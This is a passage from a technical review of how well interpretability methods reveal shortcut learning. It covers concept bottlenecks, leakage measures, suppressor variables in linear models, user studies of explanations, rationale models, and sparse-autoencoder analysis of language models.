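On the bird images, it hardly mattered which part the team covered, but these data probably exaggerate the problem. Koh and colleagues had given every bird of a species the same concept labels, even when the labelled part was hidden, so training rewarded networks for guessing a hidden tail from a visible head. On the images of everyday objects, the standard model distinguished relevant areas from unrelated ones better, although covering an unrelated object still had two thirds of the effect of covering the relevant one.

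Raman and colleagues recommend the last two designs, which represent each concept by a list of numbers instead of a single score. Their scores change less when unrelated areas disappear, but they also change very little when the relevant part does, so it isn't clear that users can trust the concept names more. Only the probabilistic model on everyday objects shows a clear difference between relevant and unrelated areas.

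The same team also searched for the change outside a concept's own area that would most alter the concept's score. They used artificial pictures in which, for example, a shape on the left gives no information about the shape on the right. In a seven-layer network with perfect accuracy, they could still move a concept's score by the full range from 0 to 1 without touching the relevant shape. In a network of the same depth, however, covering the relevant shape changed the score by 0.50 on average, while covering other shapes changed it by only 0.05. Deliberately designed changes are therefore weak evidence of which features a network ordinarily uses.

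More varied training data helped. When the training set included more combinations of concepts, a concept's score varied less between images in which the concept was equally present or absent. Raman and colleagues also give a theoretical reason why a lack of variety causes trouble. Suppose s clues from other concepts each predict a concept correctly with probability at least 1 − α, and each clue is present in at least a share β of the images. Then a predictor can ignore the concept itself and still have an error of at most

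α + (1 − β)^s.

With five clues, each present in half the images and right 95% of the time, the bound is 0.05 + 0.5⁵, or about 8%. The second term holds only if the clues occur independently, which is unlikely for the parts of a bird. Even so, high concept accuracy doesn't prove that a network uses the concept itself.

### How much a score can carry

Leakage can be surprisingly large. Margeloiu and colleagues trained models to grade arthritis in knee X-rays through a bottleneck with room for a single concept. They measured root mean square error, for which lower is better, and repeated the experiment for each of ten concepts:

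| Input to the final step | Error with one concept | Error with all ten |
|---|---|---|
| True concept values | 0.59 to 0.80 | 0.16 |
| Scores from independent training | 0.58 to 0.79 | 0.44 |
| Scores from sequential training | 0.56 to 0.76 | 0.42 |
| Scores from joint training | 0.44 to 0.50 | 0.42 |

With joint training, a single score predicted the grade nearly as well as all ten, and much better than the true value of the concept it was named after. The score must have contained a lot of other information about the grade. That information wasn't necessarily spurious, because it may have come from the nine signs of arthritis that the experimenters left out. The experiment shows that a shortcut could pass through a concept score unnoticed, but it doesn't show that this happened.

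Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, measure leakage as

I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c),

where c stands for the true concepts, ĉ for the predicted scores, y for the label, and H for the remaining uncertainty about the label. To estimate it, they train one classifier to predict the label from the true concepts and another that also receives the predicted scores. The estimate is how much the scores reduce the average logarithmic loss.

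The third row of the tag example shows how this works. Suppose that half the patients with normal hearts have the disease, and that a tag appears on 80% of the sick patients' films and none of the others. If we know only that a patient's heart is normal, we have one bit of uncertainty about the diagnosis. A score of 0.15 means the film has a tag, so the 40% of patients with that score are all sick. Of the 60% who score 0.05, one in six is sick, which leaves 0.65 bits of uncertainty. The average remaining uncertainty is 0.6 × 0.65 = 0.39 bits, so the leakage is 1 − 0.39 = 0.61 bits.

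Makonnen and colleagues tested their measure mainly on artificial data where they controlled the leakage. Their estimates usually fell when they reduced the leakage, though a few were negative, which is impossible for a true amount of information. The measure also requires the true concept labels, and it estimates how much information has leaked but not which information.

More importantly, a leakage measure can miss a shortcut inside the concept predictor. Suppose every film of an enlarged heart in the data had a tag and no film of a normal heart did. A heart score that copied the tag would equal the true concept on every film, so the leakage would be zero. Neither concept accuracy nor leakage would reveal that the model relied entirely on the tag.

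### Shortcuts in the bottleneck layer

In *Bridging Explainability and Embeddings*, Păduraru, Barbalau and colleagues (2024) argue more generally that concept bottlenecks restrict a model to concepts chosen in advance, often making it less accurate, yet do nothing about spurious correlations that the bottleneck layer itself learns. They give this in their introduction as a reason for taking a different approach and don't test it there, but the TravelingBirds and masking results suggest they are right.

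Their own method, BEE, looks for named shortcuts without a bottleneck. It uses a model such as CLIP, which represents images and phrases as lists of numbers in the same space. BEE adds a linear classifier whose weights for each class start out as the representation of the class name. Training then moves the weights, and BEE checks which phrases they have moved towards. It takes the phrases from automatic captions of the training images, removes those related to any class, and ranks the rest for class k by

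s = w_k · m − min_j ( w_j · m ),

where w_k is the weights for that class, m represents the phrase, and the minimum is over all classes. A high score means that the phrase matches this class much better than the class it matches least.

BEE identified "firemen" as a possible shortcut for the class "fire truck". Păduraru and colleagues then generated 1,000 pictures from the prompt "a photo of a peafowl" and 1,000 from "firemen and a peafowl". The classifier recognised the bird in all of the first set but in only 5.3% of the second, and it labelled 93.4% of the second set as fire trucks. This is a valid flip test only if the image generator didn't draw any fire trucks. If it drew none, BEE exposed a shortcut that no one had to suspect in advance. BEE still needs a phrase for the shortcut, though, and automatic captions would probably never include a small tag in the corner of an X-ray.

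### Possible remedies

Leakage is the easier problem to reduce. One remedy is to use hard concepts, where each score is rounded to yes or no. In the third row of the tag example, 0.15 and 0.05 would both become 0, so the tag would no longer affect the prediction. Makonnen and colleagues cite earlier work showing that hard concepts still leak, although less. With many concepts, a network could in principle encode the presence of a tag by changing its output for a concept that hardly matters.

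Developers can also penalise leakage, most simply by raising λ in joint training so that the scores stay closer to the true concepts. Or they can train the stages independently, so that f can't learn to use the extra information. Margeloiu and colleagues think independent training may be the only version that works as intended. In Koh and colleagues' experiments it was less accurate, with an error of 24% on the birds compared with 20% for joint training.

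None of this helps if the network predicts "enlarged heart" from a tag in the image, since even a hard "yes" from an independently trained model could be based entirely on the tag. Some researchers have proposed adding a direct connection from the image to the label, so that extra information doesn't have to pass through the concept scores. Raman and colleagues found that this did not stop concept scores from responding to irrelevant areas. The connection would also let the tag affect the label without passing through any named concept.

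The hospital could also add suspected artefacts to the concept list. If it labels some films for tags, the model can have a "tag" concept, and a large weight on that concept will reveal the shortcut. Like a concept test on an ordinary network, this only works for features that someone has thought of. A small weight on the tag concept doesn't show that the model ignores tags, because the heart score may still depend on them. To check for this, the hospital would have to paste tags onto films and see which concept scores changed. This would be more informative than a flip test on an ordinary network, because it would show which concept the tag had affected.

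### Concepts discovered from a trained model

Newer designs don't need people to write the list. Stammer, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *ANYBOTTLE*, start with an opaque classifier, called the teacher, and build a small bottleneck model that reproduces its predictions:

1. Train a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites the internal representation of each image patch as a combination of a few patterns from a large pool. For images, the pool has 8,192 patterns, which serve as candidate concepts.
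2. Fit a simple model to the teacher's outputs using the concepts selected so far, and find the images on which it does worst.
3. In those images, find regions that the teacher uses but the simple model doesn't, and list the patterns that are active there.
4. Add the pattern with the highest score s_j = ‖c_jᵀR‖ / ‖c_j‖, where c_j holds the activation of pattern j on every image and R holds the errors that remain. Repeat until the simple model is about as accurate as the teacher or stops improving.
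5. Have an automated agent name the selected concepts by experimenting with images.

This suits the search for unsuspected shortcuts better than a fixed list does, because a tag could become a concept without anyone having thought of tags. The lists can also be short. AnyBottle needed only 34 concepts to match its teacher on a set of photographs with ten classes. But to classify seven types of skin lesion, it needed 447 and was still 2.2 percentage points less accurate than its teacher. Hard concepts made the lists longer, for example 90 instead of 34 on the ten-class set.

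Stammer and colleagues warn that a bottleneck built to match a teacher may reproduce the teacher's shortcuts instead of exposing them. They expect a short list of concepts to make shortcuts easier for a reviewer to spot, which seems reasonable, but their experiments measure only accuracy, the number of concepts and how consistent the concepts are. They did not plant a shortcut and check whether it appeared on the list or whether anyone noticed it.

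Some of the paper's skin-lesion concepts could still help reveal shortcuts. One is "thin dark body hairs on pale skin", and another describes pale normal skin with a fine texture. The paper presents both as less consistent than most concepts, but neither describes a lesion, so someone looking for shortcuts would want to know how they affect the diagnosis. They could also be suppressor variables that help the model allow for differences in skin.

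In a less encouraging example, the agent named one concept after a fuel nozzle, although the highlighted part in several pictures was more plausibly a chainsaw handle. A wrong name can hide a shortcut, just as a misread heart concept does, so a reviewer needs to see the images as well as the names.

The list may also omit a shortcut. AnyBottle can't select a pattern that is missing from the pool, and it discards patterns that appear in too few of the images where the two models disagree. It may stop once the difference in accuracy is small enough. A marker on 1% of X-rays could therefore be left out even if the teacher always relied on it. The method also needs access to the teacher's gradients and internal representations, which a vendor may not allow.

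## Whether people read a faithful explanation correctly

People can misread an explanation even when it matches the model exactly. It is clear what a linear model with only a few weights computes, but a reader may wrongly assume that a feature with a large weight is linked to the label, or that a feature with no weight plays no part in the predictions. Both errors matter to someone looking for shortcuts. Some evidence also suggests that seeing a model's formula can distract people from its mistakes.

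### A large weight on an uninformative feature

Suppose a model detects lung disease from two measurements of an X-ray: the brightness of the lungs, x₁, and the brightness of an empty corner, x₂. Disease brightens the lungs by an amount s. The film's exposure brightens the whole image by an amount d, which has nothing to do with disease. So

x₁ = s + d and x₂ = d.

The model can recover s exactly by computing x₁ − x₂, so the best weights are 1 and −1. The corner is a suppressor variable, which the model uses only to cancel the exposure. Suppose a healthy patient's film has an exposure of 3, and a sick patient with s = 1 has a film with an exposure of 1. Their lung values are 3 and 2, so a model that used only the lungs would rank the healthy patient as sicker. Subtracting the corner values, 3 and 1, gives the correct values of s, 0 and 1.

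An engineer who reads this formula will see as much weight on an empty corner as on the lungs. Hospitals print their tags in corners, so she may well conclude that the model has learned a shortcut. A flip test won't reveal her mistake, because brightening only the corner does lower the score. If she then removes the corner from the model, its predictions will get worse.

The example comes from *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013). One channel of a brain recording contains a signal plus interference such as the heartbeat, and another contains only the interference. Haufe and colleagues worried that neuroscientists read a classifier's weights as a map of where the brain does something. They imagine an extreme case in which a surgeon uses such a map to decide where to cut.

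The uninformative feature can even get the larger weight. In another of their examples, two classes differ by 3 units on average in one channel and not at all in the other, but the noise in the two channels is correlated. The best classifier gives the uninformative channel twice the weight of the informative one. This improves the correlation between the classifier's output and the label from 0.83 to 0.92, so the weight isn't a training error.

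Sparse models have less room for uninformative features because they keep only a few, but their weights can still misrepresent where the signal is. Haufe and colleagues tested this on 100 simulated datasets with 64 channels each, where they knew which channels contained the signal. The weights of an ordinary linear classifier had a correlation of only 0.44 with the true pattern. A penalty that forces many weights to zero raised the correlation to 0.65, and one that shrinks all the weights raised it to 0.76. All the classifiers, including the sparse one, put large weights on a group of channels that contained only interference.

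*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) says that such examples refute the widely accepted idea that linear models are easy to interpret, and cites Rudin's 2019 essay as a source of that idea. That conclusion seems too strong, because a person can still read off exactly what the model computes, which is what Rudin claims. The mistake is to assume that the weight describes the disease.

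Suppressors are also common in tables of patient data. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) describes a disease that depends on blood pressure but not on age. Because normal blood pressure rises with age, a good model has to adjust for age by giving it a weight. A doctor could easily take that weight to mean that the disease becomes more or less common as people get older.

Post-hoc methods have the same problem. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) report in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* that explanation methods do not distinguish suppressors from confounders, which are features linked to the label through a common cause. So suppressors are not a reason to prefer either family.

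### Correcting the weights

Haufe and colleagues propose to replace each weight with a number that measures how the feature varies with the model's output ŷ:

aᵢ = Cov(xᵢ, ŷ) / Var(ŷ).

They call the resulting list of numbers an activation pattern. In the X-ray example, ŷ equals s. The lungs vary one for one with s, so a₁ = 1. The exposure is independent of the disease, so the corner's value, a₂, is 0. In their 64-channel simulation, the corrected patterns correlated at 0.96 to 0.99 with the true patterns.

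Clark, Wilming and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting misinterpretations of additive models*, extend this to additive models like the one that Caruana's team used for pneumonia. A curve for a suppressor can rise or fall steeply although the feature has no link to the label. Their method, PatternGAM, works in two steps:

1. Fit the additive model as usual, which gives a curve fᵢ(xᵢ) for each feature.
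2. Take each curve by itself and rescale it to bᵢfᵢ(xᵢ) + dᵢ, choosing bᵢ and dᵢ with a logistic regression that uses no other feature.

If the feature is uninformative, bᵢ is near zero and the rescaled curve is flat. The paper reports significant improvements over popular attribution methods on a benchmark of artificial images.

Clark, Wilming and colleagues also applied the method to a model that uses MIMIC-IV hospital records to predict deaths. They found ordinary suppressors, as well as somewhat informative features that the model used in the opposite direction. Someone who read a falling curve for one of these reversed features as "this protects patients" would be wrong. The model also hardly used some features that predicted death well by themselves.

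The researchers noticed the asthma problem because asthma appeared to lower the risk of death, so it would be useful to know when to trust a surprising direction like this. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, give an example in which an explanation suggests that a high body mass index lowers the risk of diabetes. The direction reverses once they account for the causal relations between the features. The asthma pattern was different, because patients with asthma did die less often in the data. Comparing the death rates of patients with and without asthma would have been enough to confirm this, and engineers can make the same comparison for any named column.

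### Why the correction does not detect shortcuts

The corrected numbers have a serious drawback for someone looking for shortcuts. They show which features correlate with the model's output, and a feature can do that even if the model doesn't use it. In the X-ray archive, for example, 80% of the positives and none of the negatives have tags. Suppose a linear model uses only the lungs, outputs 1 for "disease" and 0 for "healthy", and is correct for 85% of patients in every group. Its weight on the tag is zero, but the correction gives the tag a value of 0.56 because most of the patients the model classifies as diseased have tags.

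| Model | Feature | Weight | Corrected value | Shortcut? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lungs minus corner | Brightness of the corner | −1 | 0 | no |
| Lung reader | Tag | 0 | 0.56 | no |
| Tag rule | Tag | 1 | 1 | yes |

An engineer needs both the weights and the corrected values, because a feature is a shortcut only if the model uses it and it is linked to the label. With the weights alone, she would wrongly flag the corner, and with the corrected values alone, she would wrongly flag the tag in the lung reader. Even with both, she has to decide whether the feature belongs to the task, since a genuine sign of disease would also have high values on both measures.

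Haufe and colleagues show that the correction can depend very little on the model. For a linear model fitted by ordinary least squares, replacing the model's output with the true labels gives the same pattern, so the pattern is a fact about the data. That suits a neuroscientist who wants to learn about the brain, but not an engineer who wants to learn about the model.

Looking at features one at a time can also miss a shortcut. Martin and Haufe point out that several variables together can contain information that none of them contains alone. Suppose films have either a round or a square marker, on either the left or the right, and that disease goes with round markers on the left and square ones on the right. Neither shape nor side predicts the disease alone, but together they do, so checking each feature's link to the label separately would miss the shortcut. A purely additive model can't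 learn this pattern, but one with pair terms can. Clark, Wilming and colleagues include separate methods for pairs.

*Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) extends the correction to local explanations of non-linear models. The same caution seems to apply, since a feature's link to the label doesn't show whether a network uses it.

### When a sparse model leaves a feature out

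A missing feature can be just as misleading as a large weight. Suppose a table of patient data has one column for the tag and another for whether staff used a portable X-ray machine, and that the two columns are nearly identical because the hospital tags its portable films. These three scores then give almost the same predictions:

- 4 × tag
- 4 × portable
- 2 × tag + 2 × portable

A method that favours using few features will choose one of the first two. If it chooses "portable", the formula correctly shows that the model doesn't use the tag. But the model still separates patients by how the hospital handled them, and a reader may find "portable" reasonable because very sick patients often can't leave their beds.

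Chang, Tan and colleagues found this in real data in *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (2020). They trained several kinds of additive model on records of 6,172 defendants in Broward County, Florida, to predict whether a person would reoffend. These are the records behind the dispute over COMPAS. One kind of model cycled through all the features in turn, so that each could contribute. Another always updated the curve for whichever feature reduced the error most, which left little for weaker features to add.

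The two models were almost equally accurate, with losses of 0.586 and 0.589. But the model that used every feature showed a clear effect of race, while the sparse model showed little or none. Chang and colleagues explain that the sparse model used stronger features correlated with race in its place, so users would be unaware of a bias that might exist in the data. Removing race from the full model raised its loss by only 0.1%, which confirms that overall accuracy could not have revealed the difference.

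They also argue that sparse models neglect small groups. The sparse model's loss was 6.5% higher than the fuller model's for Asian defendants and practically the same for white defendants. This is weak evidence, because the data included only 31 Asian defendants, and the sparse model did slightly better for the 11 Native Americans. In a larger set of census records, which gives better evidence, the sparse model's loss was 19% higher for the 271 people whose race was recorded as "other", 7% higher for the 311 Native Americans, and 5% higher for white people. The increase for Black and Asian people was only slightly larger than for white people.

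To find bias, Chang and colleagues recommend models that spread weight over many features, contrary to the usual advice to keep a readable model sparse. This should also affect how we read Rudin's three-rule alternative to COMPAS. Readers can see that race is not an input, but prior offences are, and they are correlated with race, so the rules alone don't show how differently the model treats people of different races. Chang's colleagues include Caruana, however, and the method they recommend grew out of his own work on additive models.

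A readable formula therefore shows exactly how the output changes when one input changes and the others stay the same. In the portable-machine example, it shows that the model doesn't use the tag column directly. We also need the data to find out whether a feature with a weight is linked to the label, or whether the remaining features stand in for a missing one.

### Users who could see the formula

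Correct statistics don't help if people overlook the problem. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online. Participants used a linear model to help them estimate apartment prices on New York's Upper West Side. Some saw the model's weights, such as $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot, and others saw only its predictions. In most of the experiments, the model had two features for some participants and eight for others.

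Everyone received the same prediction for each apartment, so any difference between groups came from how the experimenters presented the model. This design is much cleaner than comparing two models that make different mistakes.

People who saw the weights of the two-feature model were better at guessing what it would predict, but they followed its predictions no more closely than people with an eight-feature model whose weights were hidden, although following them would have helped. The more important test measured how far people would move away from a bad prediction. It used an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the model overpriced because it adds $700,000 for two extra bathrooms regardless of the number of bedrooms.

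The last column of the table gives the difference, in standard deviations, between people who saw the weights and people who didn't. The figures are approximate and follow from the published test statistics. A positive number means that people who saw the weights corrected the mistake less.

| Experiment | People with a model | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| 1. New York prices | 998 | 0.19 |
| 2. Prices scaled down to US levels | 598 | 0.34 |
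| 3. People gave their own estimate first | 802 | 0.01, not significant |
| 4. No warning about the unusual apartment | 397 | 0.37 |
| 4. Warning about the unusual apartment | 403 | 0.00, not significant |

The effect is small to moderate, but it appeared in three separate samples. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the numbers on the screen overloaded people, who then failed to notice how odd the apartment was. The fourth experiment fits this explanation well, since the difference disappeared when a short message pointed out the unusual combination of rooms and asked people to take it into account. In the third experiment, people had studied each apartment before they saw the model, which may have had the same effect as the message.

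The experiments measured whether people corrected an error, not whether they noticed a shortcut. The error came from the number of bathrooms, a relevant feature that the model weighted badly for unusual apartments. The participants were also members of the public pricing one apartment after another, whereas an engineer auditing a model has more time and can study the formula without making predictions.

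The visible weights that distracted the participants helped the researchers, who were in a position much like the engineer's, see where the model would fail. They chose the one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms because they could see from the formula that the model would overvalue the bathrooms. They remark that this would have been harder with a black box.

An engineer or radiologist who studies the film before the explanation is probably more likely to notice a tag, or a normal heart that the model classifies as enlarged.

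### Telling right predictions from wrong ones

The apartment study used numbers in a table. For images, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021), in *HIVE*, tested explanations from both families on nearly 1,000 people. They used one post-hoc method, Grad-CAM, and three inherently interpretable models:

- BagNet, which collects evidence from small regions of the image, shows it as a heatmap and adds it up
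- ProtoPNet, the prototype network discussed earlier
- ProtoTree, which asks a series of questions about whether a prototype is present

In one task, participants saw a single prediction with its explanation and said how confident they were that the prediction was correct. In the other, they saw four predictions for the same image, each with its own explanation, and chose the one they thought was correct. The experimenters hid the class names and often used bird species, so that participants had to rely on the explanations instead of their own knowledge.

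Participants found 60% of the explanations for wrong predictions convincing. In one case the paper highlights, they picked the correct prediction out of four only 40% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. They also judged the similarity of image parts differently from the prototype models, which agrees with what Hoffmann and colleagues found by altering images. Even so, participants liked having explanations, and would have switched to a model without them only if it was 6.2 to 10.9 percentage points more accurate.

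*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) argues that the test was unfair to prototype models because participants had to rate vague qualities on a fine scale and didn't see how strongly each prototype responded. Leaving out the response strengths could matter a great deal for spotting shortcuts. In the earlier example of a ProtoPNet with one prototype for the tag and one for the lungs, the similarities were 4.6 and 0.7, so someone who saw only the two matched pictures would not know that the tag decided the result. Kim and colleagues had removed such details because their pilot studies suggested that the full explanations were too complex for most participants. Including them might have made the test fairer to the models but harder for participants.

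Someone who notices a shortcut can still do badly on a test of telling right predictions from wrong ones, because a shortcut usually produces correct answers on familiar data. If a model correctly calls a patient sick because of the tag, a participant who distrusts the prediction after seeing the tag has understood the model well, but her answer would be scored as wrong. The finding that people readily accept explanations is more relevant to whether they notice shortcuts, because a reader who finds most explanations convincing will probably also find a reason why a bright corner is harmless.

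### Which studies measure noticing

Three of the user studies described earlier come closer to answering the question. They gave participants different tasks, and some gave them more help than an engineer could expect.

| Study | Explanation | Task | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ribeiro and colleagues | LIME | Say how a wolf classifier works | Noticing a shortcut |
| Adebayo and colleagues | Maps, concept tests, training examples | Say whether to recommend a model | Distrust, which may come from noticing |
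| Donnelly and colleagues | Prototypes | Remove prototypes that show coloured squares | Finding a shortcut that people know about |
| Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues | Weights of a linear model | Correct an overpriced apartment | Catching an error |
| Kim and colleagues | Heatmaps and prototypes | Pick the correct prediction | Telling right from wrong |

Only the wolf study, which was small, asked people directly what the model was using without telling them what to look for. None of the five studies used both built-in and post-hoc explanations to show the same shortcut to people who hadn't been warned about it. Kim and colleagues compared the two kinds of explanation but didn't plant a shortcut, while Adebayo and colleagues planted one but tested only post-hoc methods.

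Researchers could easily combine the designs. They could train a prototype network and an ordinary network on the tagged X-rays, confirm with a flip test that both rely on the tag, and ask people to describe in their own words what each model uses. A second pair of networks that ignore the tag would show how often people raise false alarms.

### A sparse final layer on a trained network

Wong, Santurkar and Madry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, try to make an existing trained network easier for people to inspect. They replace only the final layer with a sparse linear one, so that each class depends on a short list of the network's internal features. They report that the networks stay highly accurate, that people find them easier to interpret, and that the short lists help to identify spurious correlations.

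This approach lies between inherently interpretable models and post-hoc explanations. The new layer is part of the model, so its weights show exactly how the listed features add up to a prediction. But the features come from an opaque network, and a user needs post-hoc methods such as pictures or attribution maps to find out what each one responds to. If a map wrongly suggests that a feature responds to the lungs, the feature's exact weight gives the user false reassurance.

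The refitted network is also a new classifier, so a hospital checking the one it bought can't assume that both use the tag to the same extent. This matters less to a developer, who could deploy the sparse version instead.

The statistical problems described above apply to the short list too. Several internal features may respond to the tag, and the sparse layer may keep only one of them, or keep a feature that responds to both the tag and something medical. A feature with a large negative weight may be a suppressor that corrects for exposure. To measure the tag's effect, an engineer could paste a tag onto some films and record how much each feature on the list changes. Multiplying each change by the feature's weight would give that feature's contribution to the change in the score, and adding up the contributions would give the tag's total effect.

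## Whether the question changes for text and language models

Most of the evidence so far comes from images and tables. Text resembles a table in that people can read an input piece by piece. If an explanation highlights "7 / 10" in a film review, the reader knows what the model has picked up, whereas a highlighted corner of an X-ray could mean several things. Many known shortcuts in text involve specific words or phrases like this. Sentiment classifiers have learned to ignore most of a film review when it states a numerical rating, and toxicity classifiers have relied too much on words for identity groups. Other shortcuts involve patterns of style or grammar that can't be identified from any single word.

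The choice between the two families also changes, because developers of language systems usually start from a large pretrained model and rarely replace it with a simple one. Most interpretable alternatives therefore add a readable stage to a pretrained model, but the large model underneath remains opaque.

### Which words a method ranks first

Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, tested whether post-hoc methods put the words of a known shortcut at the top of their rankings. They added artificial words such as "#0" and "#1" to copies of real texts and set the label of each copy to match. There were three kinds of shortcut:

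- **Single word.** "#0" means one label and "#1" the other.
- **Word in context.** "#0" and "#1" determine the label only if a third artificial word is also present.
- **Ordered pair.** Both words appear, and whichever comes first determines the label.

The texts were short film-review sentences, full film reviews about ten times as long, and Wikipedia comments labelled for toxicity. On test texts where only the artificial words could predict the label, models trained on texts containing those words were at least 99.7% accurate, while models trained on the original texts were 50% accurate. The first group must therefore have relied on the shortcut.

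The score is the share of the shortcut's words that a method ranks first, or in the top two if the shortcut has two words. The table gives the range of scores across the three collections for BERT (a pretrained language model) and an LSTM (an older design that processes text in sequence). For Integrated Gradients and LIME, it uses one of the better settings.

| Method | BERT, one word | BERT, two words | LSTM, one word | LSTM, two words |
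|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, length | 0.99 | 0.87–1.00 | 0.37–1.00 | 0.50–0.56 |
| Gradient, average | 0.39–0.44 | 0.34–0.46 | 0.25–0.59 | 0.20–0.60 |
| Gradient times input | 0.29–0.59 | 0.31–0.58 | 1.00 | 0.35–0.92 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.69–0.99 | 0.47–0.71 | 1.00 | 0.71–0.87 |
| LIME | 0.98–1.00 | 0.59–0.88 | 1.00 | 0.66–0.85 |

The first two rows use the same gradients. A model represents each word as a list of numbers, so the gradient for a word is also a list, which the user has to reduce to one score. If the list is (3, −3), its length is √18 ≈ 4.2, but its average is 0 because the two entries cancel. For BERT, the choice between length and average makes the difference between an almost perfect method and a poor one. Bastings and colleagues think this choice also explains why another team found single-word shortcuts only 12% to 13% of the time.

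No method is best for both models. The length of the gradient works very well for BERT, but for the LSTM it scores about 0.5 on two-word shortcuts, the score a method would get by always finding one word and missing the other. A method that does well on single-word shortcuts may still do poorly on pairs.

An engineer can deal with this by planting a shortcut in her own data, training the same kind of model on it, and choosing the method that finds the planted words. She has to guess the kind of shortcut, but not which words it involves.

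The results come from a single training run of each model. They cover only models that relied on the artificial words, so they don't show how often a method would highlight those words for a model that ignored them. Such false alarms were the main problem when Adebayo and colleagues planted signals in images. Bastings and colleagues doubt that a person could recognise even a simple grammatical rule from a dozen highlighted words, so the good scores may not carry over to habits of style.

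### Models that select their own evidence

A rationale model is meant to build the highlighting into the classifier. One network, the selector, picks a few words from the text, and a second, the predictor, classifies the text from those words alone. *This Reads Like That* (2023) traces the design to work from 2016, in which the two networks were trained together. If the predictor receives only "7 / 10" from a review, the user knows that nothing else in the review reached it.

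But the selector has access to the whole review, so it can signal the label through what it selects. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (2019) gives a simple example, in which the selector picks the first word of the text for one label and the last word for the other. The predictor can then be perfectly accurate by checking which end the word came from. In *A Game Theoretic Approach to Class-wise Selective Rationalization* (2019), the selector picks a comma for one label and a full stop for the other. *The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models* (2021) concludes more generally that a powerful enough selector can make the prediction itself and encode it in the selection.

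A code that looks sensible hides a shortcut better than a comma, which would look odd to a user. Suppose the selector reads "3 out of 10" and then picks the word "dull" from the same review. The predictor correctly answers "negative", and the user concludes that the model understood the criticism. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2020) describes a similar case, where a model has learned that the word "bottle" means a positive review but the selection shows ordinary words of praise.

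The small networks that choose AIM's cells have the same problem, but it is easier to test in text. An engineer can delete the rating from the review and see whether the selection or the prediction changes. If either does, the rating mattered even though the model never displayed it.

Designers have also tried to prevent hidden codes. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* proposes checking whether the words left out still predict the label, since a selector that sends a code leaves the real evidence behind. Training the selector to leave no such evidence should push it to select the rating as well as the criticism. That would help expose the shortcut, but it could also cause false alarms, because the selector would have to pick every word that predicts the label, even words the predictor didn't need.

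Pretrained models may worsen the problem. *Boosting Explainability through Selective Rationalization in Pre-trained Language Models* (2025) studied reviews that discuss appearance, aroma and palate, where opinions on one tend to go with opinions on the others. It reports that these spurious correlations influenced BERT more than an older network, so BERT selected worse rationales.

### Reading features inside a language model

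Highlighted words show where a model looked, but not what it took from them. Sparse autoencoders, which AnyBottle used to find candidate concepts, are a post-hoc way to look further inside. They express a model's internal activations x as a sum of patterns, called features:

x = Σ f_i(x) v_i + b + ε(x).

Here v_i is the direction that represents feature i, f_i(x) is how strongly the feature is active, b is a constant, and ε(x) is the error, the part the autoencoder does not capture. Training penalises the error and the total activity of the features, so only a few are active at once.

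Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, used these features to find and remove a shortcut. They trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses by their biographies, on top of a small language model called Pythia-70M. Every professor in the training data was a man and every nurse was a woman. Their method, SHIFT, works as follows:

1. For each feature, estimate how the classifier's performance on the training data would change if the feature were zero.
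2. Have a person inspect the influential features. For each one, the person sees passages where it is active and the words it makes more or less likely.
3. Set the features that seem irrelevant to the task to zero.
4. Optionally, train the classifier further on the same data.

The procedure selected 67 features, and the researchers judged 55 of them irrelevant, including some that promoted language associated with women. They then tested the classifier on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. On this test, a classifier that used only gender would score 50% for profession, 100% for gender and 0% for its worst group.

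| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| Concept bottleneck | 83.3% | 60.1% | 67.7% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT with further training | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 features chosen with gender labels | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

This is good evidence for post-hoc explanation in the situation where Rudin's argument seemed strongest. Gender predicted the label perfectly in the training data, so no accuracy test on similar data could have revealed the shortcut. People found it by inspecting features, and setting those features to zero confirmed that the classifier had relied on them. The features they chose worked at least as well as features chosen using gender labels. The same approach failed with individual neurons because the researchers could interpret almost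 none of them.

However, the people who judged the features had designed the experiment, so they knew that gender was the shortcut. Gender is also easy to recognise in a list of words. We therefore don't know whether someone without this knowledge would have noticed a less familiar shortcut, such as a phrase that one website adds to its biographies. The autoencoders also left 1% to 15% of the variation in the activations unexplained, and that part could contain a shortcut.

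### Later results on sparse autoencoders

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, replaced the human judge with a language model, which had no stake in the result. The method still removed unwanted signals, both from Pythia-70M and from the larger Gemma-2-2B. They score it by

S = (A_after − A_before) / (A_ideal − A_before),

where each A is an accuracy on balanced data and A_ideal comes from a classifier trained on the intended label. By this measure, the original experiment would score (88.5 − 61.9) / (93.0 − 61.9) ≈ 0.86 before further training. The automated judge often overlooked features related to a concept, though, and its agreement with human ratings was only moderate (a kappa of 0.44 for gender, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). Two of SHIFT's inventors also worked on this study, so it isn't an independent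 replication.

A later benchmark, *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), gave less encouraging results. It compared more than 200 autoencoders of seven types. Most types became worse at removing spurious correlations as the number of features grew from about 4,000 to 65,000. Only Matryoshka autoencoders, which learn broad and narrow features together, generally improved, but their advantage did not appear on a smaller language model.

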